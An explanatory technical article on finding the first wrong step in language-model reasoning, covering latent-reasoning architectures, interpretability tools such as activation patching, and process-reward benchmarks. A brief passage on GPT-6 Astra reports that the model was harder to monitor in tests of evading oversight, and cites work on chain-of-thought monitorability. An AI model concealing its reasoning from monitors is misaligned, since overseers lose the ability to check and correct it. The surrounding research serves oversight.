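# Locating and debugging errors in multi-step reasoning when the intermediate steps cannot be read

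## What it means to locate a reasoning error, and what each kind of model leaves to inspect

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It usually does better on multi-step problems if it writes out its intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. Some newer designs use latent reasoning, which keeps the intermediate work in hidden vectors, the lists of numbers that pass between the layers of the network, and puts little or none of it into words. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes both as the same two-stage process, in which the model builds a trace of intermediate states from the question, then produces an answer from the question and the trace.

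Locating an error means finding the point in the trace where a wrong answer began. With a written trace, a reviewer can read to the first bad line, correct it and let the model continue. A latent trace consists of vectors rather than text, so the reviewer has to work out what they represent before checking whether any of them is wrong.

### Four grades of diagnosis

A small arithmetic problem from *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) illustrates the task. Carmen needs 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 minutes for a sudoku. Over a weekend she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. How long did she spend? The gold trace, a known correct sequence of steps, is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70. The model in the study got this right. A faulty trace, invented here, would be 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 45, 30 + 45 = 75.

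*Detection* means recognizing that the answer, 75, is wrong. Anyone with the answer key can do this without access to the reasoning. If there is no key, detection has to rely on some signal from the run itself.

*Localization* means identifying the step that contains the error. The usual target is the first error step, the earliest one that is false or does not follow from the steps before it. Here, that step is 5 × 8 = 45. The next line, 30 + 45 = 75, also contains a wrong number, but its arithmetic is sound, so marking that line would send the correction to the wrong place. A step that differs from a gold trace is not necessarily an error, since a valid solution could calculate Carmen's sudokus before her crosswords. Dilgren and Wiegreffe collected between one and ten valid traces for each problem in their arithmetic set, with a median of five.

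*Explanation* identifies the mechanism that produced the error. The model might have misread the 8 as a 9, retrieved the wrong product, or used a shortcut that usually works on similar problems. The written line could look the same in all these cases, so it is possible to locate an error without being able to explain it.

*Repair* means correcting the faulty step so that the model reaches the right answer. If 45 is replaced with 40 and the model redoes the last line, it should get 70. Of the four grades, repair is the easiest for an experiment to appear to reach. Overwriting the last line with 70 also produces the right answer, and rerunning the model with some randomness may too, but neither locates the error. A changed answer is evidence of where the error is only if the same kind of edit at other steps doesn't change the answer.

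### How each kind of reasoner carries its work forward

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, turns each input token into a vector (its embedding) and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. At position *t* the last layer leaves a hidden vector *h*ₜ. An output matrix *W* converts that vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

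$$p(x_{t+1}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_t)$$

In a chain of thought, the model picks a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs again. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) defines the process the same way, with each new sequence formed by adding the transformer's output token to the end of the old one. The text determines the input to every later step, so a reviewer who changes 45 to 40 and deletes everything after it puts the model in the same state as if it had written 40 itself.

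Continuous-thought models skip the choice of a token. The first to become widely studied was Coconut, which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced. A special marker after the question switches the model into latent mode. From there the hidden vector at each position becomes the input at the next one:

$$\text{input}_{t+1} = h_t \qquad \text{where ordinary text generation has} \qquad \text{input}_{t+1} = e(x_{t+1})$$

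with *e* standing for the embedding. After a number of vectors that the experimenters fix in advance, a second marker switches the model back to text and it writes the answer.

Coconut learns this through a curriculum that starts with written solutions. At stage *k*, the trainers replace the first *k* written steps with *k* × *c* latent thoughts, where *c* = 2 for arithmetic. On Carmen's problem, stage one would replace "10 × 3 = 30" with two vectors and leave the model to write the other two equations. By stage three, the model would have six vectors and write only the answer. A further stage removes any written steps that remain in longer solutions. At every stage, the training loss covers only the remaining text, so it doesn't require the second pair of vectors in Carmen's problem to hold the number 40. Hao and colleagues point out that this trains the vectors to help predict the text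 that follows, rather than to compress the steps they replaced.

CODI (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same loop but passes each hidden vector through a small learned two-layer network before feeding it back. Its training is quite different, because one model is both teacher and student. It learns to write out the full chain of thought as the teacher, and to produce six latent thoughts and then the answer as the student.

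The training loss is a weighted sum of three terms. Two reward correct text, one for the teacher and one for the student. The third, the distillation term, measures the distance between the teacher's and the student's hidden vectors across all layers at a single token, the colon in "The answer is:". Without this term, accuracy on the standard arithmetic test fell from 43.7% to 24.5%. Shen and colleagues also removed the last step from the teacher's chain, because the teacher could otherwise copy the result from there and its vectors at the colon would carry little of the reasoning. Leaving that step in lowered accuracy to 31.7%. The distillation term applies only after all six thoughts are over, so someone looking for an error has no targets for the thoughts themselves.

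Recurrent-depth models put the loop somewhere else. They still generate ordinary tokens, but run some of their layers many times before each one. Huginn, which Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained, has three parts. A prelude *P* of two layers encodes the input, a recurrent block *R* of four layers updates a hidden state *r* times, and a coda *C* of two layers turns the final state into probabilities for the next token:

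$$e = P(x), \qquad s_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}) \ \text{ for } i = 1,\dots,r, \qquad p = C(s_r)$$

The starting state *s*₀ is random noise, and the encoded input *e* enters again at every pass. With *r* = 32 passes, the eight stored layers unroll into 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. Geiping and colleagues drew the number of passes at random for each batch and trained on ordinary next-token prediction, so the latent steps had no labels. Ouro, another recurrent-depth family, repeats its whole stack of layers. Models of this kind can also write a chain of thought, which gives a reviewer both the text and the looped computation that produced each word.

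### What "step" refers to

In a written chain of thought, a step is a sentence or an equation. People choose where one step ends and the next begins, but each resulting step makes a claim that is true or false.

In Coconut and CODI, "step" tends to mean a position in a sequence of latent thoughts whose length the experimenters set. Dilgren and Wiegreffe gave every problem six vectors, though the gold traces in their arithmetic data run from one step to eight, so a one-step problem has five extra positions and an eight-step problem has two too few. A single vector may also hold more than one candidate. Hao and colleagues examined a logic puzzle in which the model must find a path through a network of invented categories. After the first latent thought, the model gave its highest probability, 0.33, to one category. After the second, it gave 0.87 to a category on a different branch. They interpret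 this as a search that keeps several paths open, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe dispute that. Under either interpretation, a reviewer who treated the top candidate as the step would have marked an error in a run that reached the right answer.

In Huginn, a step is one pass of the loop, which of all the kinds of step here corresponds least closely to a step of an argument. The model runs these passes for every token it emits, even "the". Geiping and colleagues compare the loop to gradient descent, which starts from an arbitrary guess and repeatedly improves it, so early states are normally wrong. If the first error is the earliest state that does not match the solution, then in Huginn it is always the initial noise. A useful definition would instead identify the pass after which the state could no longer recover, or the pass at which it settled on a wrong value.

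Steps can also overlap. The two products in Carmen's problem do not depend on each other, and only the sum needs both. Xu and Sato treat problems like this as graphs and prove that a sufficiently large latent reasoner can evaluate a graph in a number of iterations proportional to its depth, computing all the operations at the same level together. Their construction for a chain of thought needs a number of steps proportional to the total number of operations. Carmen's problem has two levels and three operations. The theorem concerns what such networks can represent, and a trained model need not work that way, but a latent trace may have no order between 30 and 40 because the model may compute them at the same time.

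### Three instruments for reading a vector

The *logit lens* takes the least compute of the inspection methods. It passes a hidden vector through the model's own output layer and lists the top-ranked tokens, with no training and no second run. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied it to Coconut on Carmen's problem, they numbered the vectors 0 to 6 and found that the top token was 30 at vector 1, 40 at vector 4 and 70 at vector 6. The operands 5 and 8 ranked second and third at vector 3, just before their product. In the invented faulty run, we would hope to see 45 at vector 4.

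The lens assumes that an intermediate vector encodes information the same way as the final one, which is not always true. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) therefore compare the plain lens on Huginn with a "coda lens", which sends the vector through the coda before the output layer. On the same vector, one lens gave unrelated English words and the other gave digits.

A *probe* learns the model's code from examples. The investigator collects hidden vectors from many problems, records a quantity that each problem should involve, and trains a small classifier or regression to predict the quantity from the vector. For Carmen's problem, one could gather vector 4 from a few thousand two-product problems and fit a regression to the value of the second product. If the probe then predicts 45 instead of 40 on the failed run, the model may have gotten the second product wrong.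 Probing has heavier requirements, since somebody must know the correct intermediate values for all the training problems, and a probe can detect only the quantity it was trained to predict. The probe may also compute that quantity itself. If a vector holds 5 and 8 separately, a flexible probe might multiply them to get 40, and the investigator would wrongly conclude that the model had computed the product.

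*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) mainly argues that a model does not necessarily use the information that an investigator can read from its vectors. This limits both instruments, since a 45 in vector 4 could be a by-product that plays no part in the answer.

*Activation patching* directly tests whether a model uses the information in a hidden vector by changing that vector. Aswal and colleagues apply it to latent thoughts in three runs. The clean run processes one problem, and the corrupted run processes a partner problem with a different answer. The patched run repeats the corrupted run but replaces the hidden vector at a single position and layer with its counterpart from the clean run. For Carmen's problem, the partner might have 9 sudokus instead of 8, so the second product is 45 and 75 is now the correct total. If copying vector 4 from the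 8-sudoku run into the 9-sudoku run changes the answer from 75 to 70, the vector carries the second product and the answer depends on it.

Because answers can also move part of the way, they score the effect with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another:

$$\mathrm{IE} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\text{clean} \,\|\, \text{patched})}{\mathrm{KL}(\text{clean} \,\|\, \text{corrupted})}$$

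averaged over the tokens of the answer. A value of 1 means that the patch restored the clean output completely, 0 that it did nothing, and a negative value that it made matters worse. If the corrupted run sat at a divergence of 2.0 from the clean one and the patch brought this to 0.5, the effect would be 0.75.

To use patching on a real failure, the engineer copies vectors from a run that worked into the run that failed. Replacing any vector downstream of the mistake may fix the answer, even if that vector only holds the total, so a single successful patch does not locate the error. The engineer has to test each position and find the earliest one that works. Even then, the model may be drawing the same quantity from several places at once, in which case no single patch has much effect. Shen and colleagues describe CODI as fully deterministic, so rerunning a failed question produces the same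 failure, and the successful run has to come from a reworded or similar problem, or from another model.

### How large these models are, and whether any frontier model is one

Most of the evidence on continuous thoughts comes from GPT-2, released in 2019, and a Llama 3.2 model with about one billion parameters. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) extends both Coconut and CODI to a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. Hao and colleagues also tried Coconut on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, but the results were weak. At 8 billion, Coconut scored 43.6% on the arithmetic test, against 42.2% for the same model answering without reasoning.

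The training sets are narrow. The main one, GSM8k-Aug, has 385,620 grade-school word problems, which its makers expanded from a smaller set with the help of GPT-4. Its usual version gives the solutions only as equations. The two logic sets, ProntoQA and ProsQA, have 9,000 and 17,886 training problems. Coconut on GPT-2 answers 34.1% of the arithmetic test correctly, so there are many failures to diagnose, roughly two in every three problems.

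Huginn is a general language model with 3.5 billion parameters, trained on 800 billion tokens of text weighted heavily towards code and mathematics. It is still the usual test case for deep loops. *Late Entry in Looped Language Models* (2026) runs it at 32 passes and runs Ouro, which comes in sizes of 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, at four. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) looked for open looped models that could reason well and let the experimenter vary the number of loops, and found only the Ouro family.

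The evidence that a deployed frontier model belongs in this group is less clear than the headlines of September 2026 suggested. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. According to the online commentary *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, the outlet claimed that the approach resembles the one Geiping and colleagues introduced. Fortune (2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several of his colleagues criticized the report as alarmist and said that the company had limited how far it uses the looped architecture. That comes close to confirming that Astra loops some of its layers, but it doesn't describe the model. Pachocki also said, as 华尔街见闻 reports in *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, that the depth of current frontier models'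 computation graphs, including Astra's, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That bound limits how long a calculation can run before the model has to emit a token, but it does not show whether any layers repeat.

Astra does write a chain of thought. Axios (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI acknowledged the model was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, though the company said it still appears to struggle to conceal the reasoning that complex tasks need. This does not prove that Astra uses latent reasoning. Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, observes that reusing layers does not by itself suppress a visible chain of thought, and that a larger model without loops might also need fewer written steps. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues still called Astra's looped design speculation.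 When they compared small looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth, they found no evidence that the looped ones were systematically harder to monitor.

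## Marking the first wrong step in a written chain of thought

A reviewer can find the bad line in Carmen's written solution in a few seconds. Researchers have made this kind of reading a formal task, mostly to train and test models that can do it without a person. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the task in a form that much of the later work reuses. The annotator receives a problem and a solution split into steps *s*₀, …, *s*ₙ₋₁, and returns the index of the earliest step that contains an error, or −1 if every step is correct.

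### Split, judge, stop

Marking the first wrong step requires dividing the solution into steps. The easy method is to split it at the blank lines that language models usually leave between paragraphs. Zheng and colleagues found the resulting steps too uneven, because some solutions had a blank line after every fragment while others put several deductions in one paragraph. They removed all the line breaks and had a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, insert new ones between logically complete steps. The model altered the content of fewer than 0.5% of the solutions, and they discarded any whose final answer changed.

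The annotator then goes through the steps in order and checks whether each one is true and follows from the question and the steps before it. Typical errors are a wrong calculation, an invalid deduction, a misunderstood concept, and a missing condition or justification. The ProcessBench annotators did not have to record the type of error, because the team considered the categories too hard to apply, so the labels give only the error's location.

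The annotator stops at the first wrong step. In Carmen's faulty solution, step 0 (10 × 3 = 30) is correct and step 1 (5 × 8 = 45) is wrong, so the annotator records the label 1 and does not grade 30 + 45 = 75.

That last line, a correct sum with a wrong number in it, has no clear grade. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, avoid the problem by labelling prefixes instead of single steps. A prefix is the question plus the first *t* steps, and its label *y*ₜ is 1 if it contains an error anywhere and 0 if it does not. Adding more steps can't remove an error from the text, so

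$$y_{t+1} \ge y_t$$

Carmen's three prefixes get the labels 0, 1 and 1, and the first error is the step where the label changes. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead adopted the convention that graders mark every step derived from an earlier mistake as wrong, as a strict mathematics competition would. Both rules place the first error at the same step.

An engineer can also use the label to see how much of a failed solution is worth keeping. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, examined 3,000 failed solutions from training runs and found at least one correct step before the first error in 88% of them. On average, the correct part made up 34% of the steps. For the 30 problems of a 2025 mathematics competition, they cut the failed solutions just before their first errors and sampled 32 continuations from each cut. On eight problems that the model had failed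 in all 32 original attempts, at least one saved prefix led to the right answer. Some of this gain may come from the extra tries, since 32 prefixes with 32 continuations each amount to 1,024 new attempts.

### Who supplies the labels, and at what cost

The best-known set of human step labels is PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues published in 2023. Researchers use it to train process reward models, which score each step of a solution rather than only its final answer. Pisano and Navigli (2026) report in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* that the annotators rated steps as good, neutral or bad, and qualified by agreeing with reference labels more than 75% of the time. They infer that up to a quarter of the labels may be wrong.

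Harder problems take longer to label. Pandit and colleagues needed over 500 hours of expert work to label 200 olympiad solutions with a total of 1,860 steps, or about two and a half hours per solution and 16 minutes per step.

A stronger language model can mark the first wrong step for far less money. In one run, it reads the solution and identifies the step, usually with an explanation, but any mistakes it makes end up in the labels.

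Math-Shepherd, another widely used dataset, labels steps without asking anyone whether they are correct. It cuts each solution after every step, has a language model write several continuations from that point, and counts how many reach the known final answer. A step with a high success rate counts as good. Suppose we do this for Carmen's faulty solution with ten continuations per cut, using two different models to write them. The counts are invented.

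| Last line before the cut | Model that rarely rechecks its work | Model that often rechecks its work |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 3 = 30 | 9 of 10 correct | 9 of 10 correct |
| 5 × 8 = 45 | 1 of 10 correct | 7 of 10 correct |
| 30 + 45 = 75 | 0 of 10 correct | 1 of 10 correct |

With the first model, the success rate drops sharply at 5 × 8 = 45, where the error is. The second model usually recalculates the wrong product, so its success rate stays high until the solution states a total. If we call a step bad when fewer than half the continuations succeed, then using the second model we would mark the error one line too late, at 30 + 45 = 75.

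The method can also mark an error too early. A valid step may start an approach that the model writing the continuations cannot finish, so the success rate drops at a step that needs no correction. Zheng and colleagues point out that the labels depend heavily on which model writes the continuations, and that a continuation can reach the right answer through further mistakes and still count as a success. The method also takes a lot of computation. Carmen's three lines need 30 continuations, and a 16-step solution would need 160.

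Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, a process reward model released in 2025, combines this method with a judge model that double-checks the labels.

### Training without step labels

Final answers are much easier to check than steps, so several groups have tried to recover the location of an error from the final result alone. Jia and colleagues start from the principle that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link. Their model assigns each prefix a probability *p*ₜ of containing an error, then combines these into one prediction for the whole solution:

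$$\hat p = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

Training compares this prediction with whether the final answer was wrong. More suspicious prefixes get larger weights, and the setting α controls how much larger. If the model gave Carmen's three prefixes probabilities of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, the combined prediction with α = 1 would be 0.75, between their average of 0.63 and their maximum of 0.9.

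Jia and colleagues tried using the maximum, which is the more literal version of the weakest-link principle. The model learned to make a meaningful prediction only at the final prefix. That prefix contains the whole solution, so it is enough to predict whether the answer is wrong, and training did not require the model to locate the first error.

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, do without the final answers too. They write a plus or minus sign after each step and read off the probability that an ordinary language model gives to each sign. The score for a first error at step *j* is

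$$S(j) = \log p_j^{-} + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^{+}$$

with the first term left out when the candidate is "no error". For Carmen's solution, suppose the model gives a plus after the first line a probability of 0.95 and a minus after the second a probability of 0.7. An error at the second line then has a joint probability of 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67. If the model would give the third line a minus with probability 0.6 after two pluses, an error there gets only 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.6, or about 0.17.

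To train their process reward model, Gadetsky and colleagues score many solutions in one long input, so that each judgment can draw on the earlier ones. They had to add a correction because the joint score could become very high when every solution had its error marked at the same position, regardless of where the errors actually were.

In some domains a program can label the steps. Pisano and Navigli generated nearly a million steps from formal planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks, and had a planner grade each move. It gives 0 to an impossible move, 0.25 to one that makes the goal unreachable, 0.5 to a detour that the solver must undo, 0.75 to a valid but wasteful move, and 1 to an optimal one. Most reasoning lacks the formal description this method needs, but where it is available, the labels can distinguish a fatal mistake from a recoverable detour.

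### Measuring whether a model finds the right step

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions that twelve open models wrote to problems from four datasets. GSM8K has grade-school problems, and MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH go up to olympiad level. Three annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics read each solution alongside the reference answer. If they disagreed, Zheng and colleagues added a fourth annotator and then a fifth until three gave the same label.

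About 30% of the solutions were discarded because no three annotators agreed or, rarely, because the annotators found no error behind a wrong answer. Among the solutions that were kept, the first three annotators had agreed on only 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions, compared with 95.9% of the correct GSM8K solutions. Discarding disputed cases makes the answer key more reliable, but it also removes the errors that are hardest to locate.

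The benchmark scores a model by the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on flawed solutions, where it must name the exact step, and one on correct solutions, where it must find no error:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_{\text{flawed}}\,a_{\text{correct}}}{a_{\text{flawed}} + a_{\text{correct}}}$$

A model that finds the first wrong step in 60% of flawed solutions and accepts 90% of correct ones has a harmonic mean of 2 × 0.6 × 0.9 / 1.5, or 72%, compared with an ordinary average of 75%. The difference grows as the two accuracies move further apart, and a model that approves everything scores zero instead of 50%. Models often fail this way. On the first-error task in Hard2Verify, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had an ordinary average of 49.4% and a harmonic mean of 2.5%, which implies about 98% accuracy on correct solutions and 1% on flawed ones.

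In 2024, Zheng and colleagues prompted general models to criticize the solutions. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9, the open model QwQ-32B-Preview scored 71.5 and GPT-4o scored 61.9. The process reward models available at the time did worse, and one trained on Math-Shepherd scored 31.5.

In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same benchmark to test several newer training methods. Their own method combines a fifth of PRM800K with a larger set of solutions labelled only by outcome. The table compares their results with those for the other sources of labels. Each score is an average over the four problem sets.

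| Source of the training signal | Base model | ProcessBench score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own confident predictions, with some human labels | Qwen3-4B | 2.1 | Gan and colleagues |
| Repeated continuations | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.8 | Jia and colleagues |
| Final answers, weakest-link weighting | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 40.2 | Jia and colleagues |
| No labels, joint scoring | Qwen2.5-14B | 48.4 | Gadetsky and colleagues |
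| Human step labels | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 56.5 | Zheng and colleagues |
| Human step labels plus final outcomes | Qwen3-4B | 65.8 | Gan and colleagues |
| Continuations filtered by a judge model | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 70.5 | Gan and colleagues |

These models differ in size and training data, so small gaps between their scores mean little. The gap between the model trained on continuations and the one trained on human labels is harder to dismiss, because both started from the same 7-billion-parameter base and the one trained on human labels scored twice as high. On Omni-MATH, the hardest set, the model trained on continuations scored only 8.1. The unsupervised model beat the language model it came from, which averaged about 37 when it judged solutions one at a time. Gadetsky and colleagues acknowledge that the unsupervised model may still be worse than the best supervised models at locating errors.

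The score of 2.1 comes from pseudo-labelling, a standard shortcut. Gan and colleagues let the model label a step whenever it was at least 90% sure either way, then trained it on those labels. The score is a harmonic mean of two accuracies, so one of them must have been about 2% or less, and the model's high confidence evidently did not help locate errors. The model began labelling at the start of training, so it may have been reinforcing early mistakes.

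A process reward model can be useful without locating errors well. Gadetsky and colleagues had ten of these models choose the best of eight answers to each problem, and the models' average accuracies all fell between 60.0% and 60.8%. Math-Shepherd reached 60.4% and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM 60.6%, although their ProcessBench scores are about 39 points apart. Choosing a good answer only requires detecting that a solution contains an error, not finding where it is, so a vendor's claim that a reward model improves final answers is weak evidence that it can show a reviewer the first wrong step.

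### Harder proofs and longer traces

Hard2Verify uses 80 recent olympiad-level problems, with solutions from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the problems are open-ended, so they have no short answer to check against. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scores 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Pandit and colleagues found that weak verifiers marked nearly every step as correct.

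Even the strongest verifiers of 2025 were much better at detecting that a proof had failed than at locating the error. GPT-5 did best at identifying the first wrong step, with a score of 69.7, but it scored 89.5 when the researchers used its step-by-step verdicts only to decide whether a whole solution was sound. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a larger gap, scoring 85.5 on whole solutions and 52.5 on identifying the first wrong step.

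PRMBench uses a language model to insert errors into correct solutions, so the location of each error is certain. Pandit and colleagues object that these errors may not resemble the ones that models make on their own.

These solutions are all fairly short and tidy, whereas reasoning models write traces that run to thousands of words and include false starts and revisions. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeltaBench, built from 1,236 such traces, averaging 4,418 tokens, in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. The team grouped the steps into sections, about 16 per trace, each covering one sub-task. Annotators labelled every faulty section, not only the first, and for each one recorded the first wrong step, an explanation and a correction.

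The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 40.8. This score combines the share of faulty sections it found with the share of sections it flagged that were actually faulty, so it can't be compared directly with a ProcessBench score. DeepSeek-R1 was 36% worse at critiquing its own traces than those of other reasoning models, which is a reason not to rely on a model to find its own mistakes.

### When the first wrong step is the wrong place to look

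The stopping rule works poorly on long traces in which the solver corrects its own mistakes. Suppose that Carmen's solver writes 5 × 8 = 45, then "Wait, 5 × 8 is 40", and finishes with 70. Under the prefix rule, every label from the bad product onwards is 1, even though the solver corrected it. If the solver later makes a second mistake and ends with a wrong answer, the annotator will have already stopped at the first mistake, which didn't cause the wrong answer. For debugging, it would be more useful to mark the first error that the solver never corrected.

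Gan and colleagues build that idea into their model. At each step it estimates a break probability αₜ, that sound reasoning goes wrong, and a repair probability βₜ, that faulty reasoning recovers. The probability *g*ₜ that the current reasoning has no unresolved error is then

$$g_t = g_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-g_{t-1})\beta_t$$

If *g* has fallen to 0.1 after the bad product, and the line beginning "Wait" has a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.8, *g* rises to about 0.82. In the trained model, though, moving *g*ₜ₋₁ from 0 to 1 would raise *g*ₜ by only 0.09 at the median step, so *g*ₜ depended mostly on the current prefix rather than the previous state. PRM800K provides no examples of repair because its annotators stopped at the first error, so the repair estimates have to come from final outcomes.

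Backtracking alone is a poor signal of failure. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, studied 6,000 competition-mathematics traces from Qwen3-8B and found that an early, isolated correction was often compatible with a right answer. In wrong traces, the reversals were more often serious and persistent, and they clustered late. A reviewer with a long failed trace might therefore start with a late cluster of reversals, though the cluster may result from a much earlier error. He et al. judged about 68% of the reflections in their traces useless, so a model that writes "wait" has not necessarily fixed anything.

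Some errors never affect the answer. Carmen's solver might remark that she finished 12 puzzles in all, when the total is 11, and never use the number again. If the trace went wrong for some other reason, that remark would still be its first error step. Unused remarks are common in long traces, where He and colleagues found 27% of sections redundant. An annotator who marks the remark has followed the procedure, but only editing that line could show whether it caused the wrong answer.

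Faulty steps can also lead to a correct answer. If the solver wrote 10 × 3 = 35, 5 × 8 = 35 and 35 + 35 = 70, the two mistakes would cancel and a check of the final answer would miss them. Among solutions with correct answers, Zheng and colleagues found at least one wrong step in 3.5% of those from GSM8K, 18.8% from MATH, 32.2% from OlympiadBench and 51.8% from Omni-MATH. The rates rose with problem difficulty for every model in the study, but they may differ for newer models because the solutions came from open models of 2024.

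This undermines training on final answers, because the method of Jia and colleagues treats every solution with a correct answer as free of errors. When they instead derived whole-solution labels from PRM800K's human step labels, which avoids this mislabeling, a smaller model came close to one trained on the step labels. Much of the shortfall in their main results may therefore come from flawed solutions with correct answers rather than from the lack of step labels.

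Finally, the location of an error depends on how the text is divided into steps. If Carmen's solver puts the whole calculation in one sentence, the label can only point to that sentence, and the reviewer still has to find the wrong product inside it. Shorter steps locate the error more precisely but leave fragments that make no complete claim. Annotators who agree about the mistake may then disagree about which step contains it, and the benchmark counts an answer that is off by one step as a complete miss.

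The model can set the boundaries between steps in advance by writing its solution as numbered thoughts, each complete in itself. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) compares this with ordinary free text. In both cases, the model relied on an outside checker to tell it that its answer was wrong, then had to find the error, go back and try again. Numbered thoughts led to more successful corrections than free text, and the gains were more uniform.

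## Editing written steps to test which one caused the wrong answer

Suppose Carmen's faulty solution opens with the remark "She solved 12 puzzles in all", which no later step uses. The remark is the first error step, but the wrong total still comes from 5 × 8 = 45.

A line can also lead to a wrong answer without being false. If the solver had begun with "First I'll average the two times", it would have made no false claim, but it would probably have gone on to compute 7.5 × 11 = 82.5. To find the line that a wrong answer depends on, an engineer can change one line at a time, let the model finish the solution and see whether the answer changes.

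### Correct the line, continue, compare

The engineer first keeps the trace up to and including the suspected line, deletes the rest and has the model continue *n* times, with some randomness in its choice of words. This gives a baseline success rate, *p*ₖ. The engineer then corrects the line and repeats the process to get a second rate, *p*꜀. The effect of the error, with an approximate 95% interval, is

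$$(p_c - p_k) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_c(1-p_c) + p_k(1-p_k)}{n}}$$

Here are invented counts for two of the lines, with 50 continuations in each condition.

| Suspected line | Right answers with the line kept | Right answers with the line corrected | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She solved 12 puzzles in all" | 44 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 2 (−10 to 14) |
| 5 × 8 = 45 | 6 of 50 | 47 of 50 | 82 (71 to 93) |

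With the remark corrected, the model gets the right answer 90% of the time, but it does almost as well with the wrong remark still in place, because it usually calculates 5 × 8 correctly when it gets another try. Without that baseline, the remark would have looked like the cause, since the original run failed. The interval for the remark's effect is wide, so these counts can't rule out a modest effect. Narrowing it to 3 percentage points either way would take about 835 continuations in each condition.

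The correction also has to be true and follow from the lines before it, which rules out overwriting the last line with 70. On harder problems, a correct line gives the model a piece of the solution it might never have found, so the success rate may rise even if the original line did little harm. Letting the model write its own replacement avoids this problem.

The method also requires inserting text into the model's own reasoning. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, could do this only with models they ran themselves. The interfaces to closed models generally require users to put the edited step in the question, where the model may treat it as part of the problem or as a distraction.

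### Cutting the trace short and inserting mistakes

Two older tests change the trace without correcting anything. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) applied both to a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks. The model's chains of thought averaged only four sentences.

In the truncation test, each chain was cut after every sentence and the model had to answer straight away. The chain changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. Cutting Carmen's solution after each line would show when the model first settles on 75, which narrows the search for the error.

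In the other test, a language model put a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning, and the model under study continued from there. Averaged over where the mistake was placed, the answer changed roughly half the time on the algebra problems and 7% of the time on the easiest science set. The test measures whether the answer depends on a step, including steps that were originally correct. An unchanged answer could mean either that the model ignored the mistake or that it noticed and fixed it.

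The multiple-choice format adds some noise. In one example, the right answer was 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. The inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, so the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and it chose 4.67%. It could just as easily have chosen 7.2%, which is slightly closer to 6%, and then the mistake would have seemed to have no effect. Comparing the calculated values instead of the chosen options avoids this problem.

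These results are now mainly of historical interest because current reasoning models write far longer traces. Truncation can also miss the effect of a step that influences the answer only through later steps, since the model has to answer immediately and never writes them. This flaw matters more as traces get longer.

### Resampling a sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, get around this by letting the model finish. For each sentence *Sᵢ*, they go back to the point just before it and have the model write 100 new continuations, each beginning with a replacement sentence *Tᵢ*. They compare the final answers with those from 100 continuations that keep *Sᵢ*. Some replacements merely reword the original, so they keep only those that differ in meaning:

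$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\ \|\ p(A)\,\big]$$

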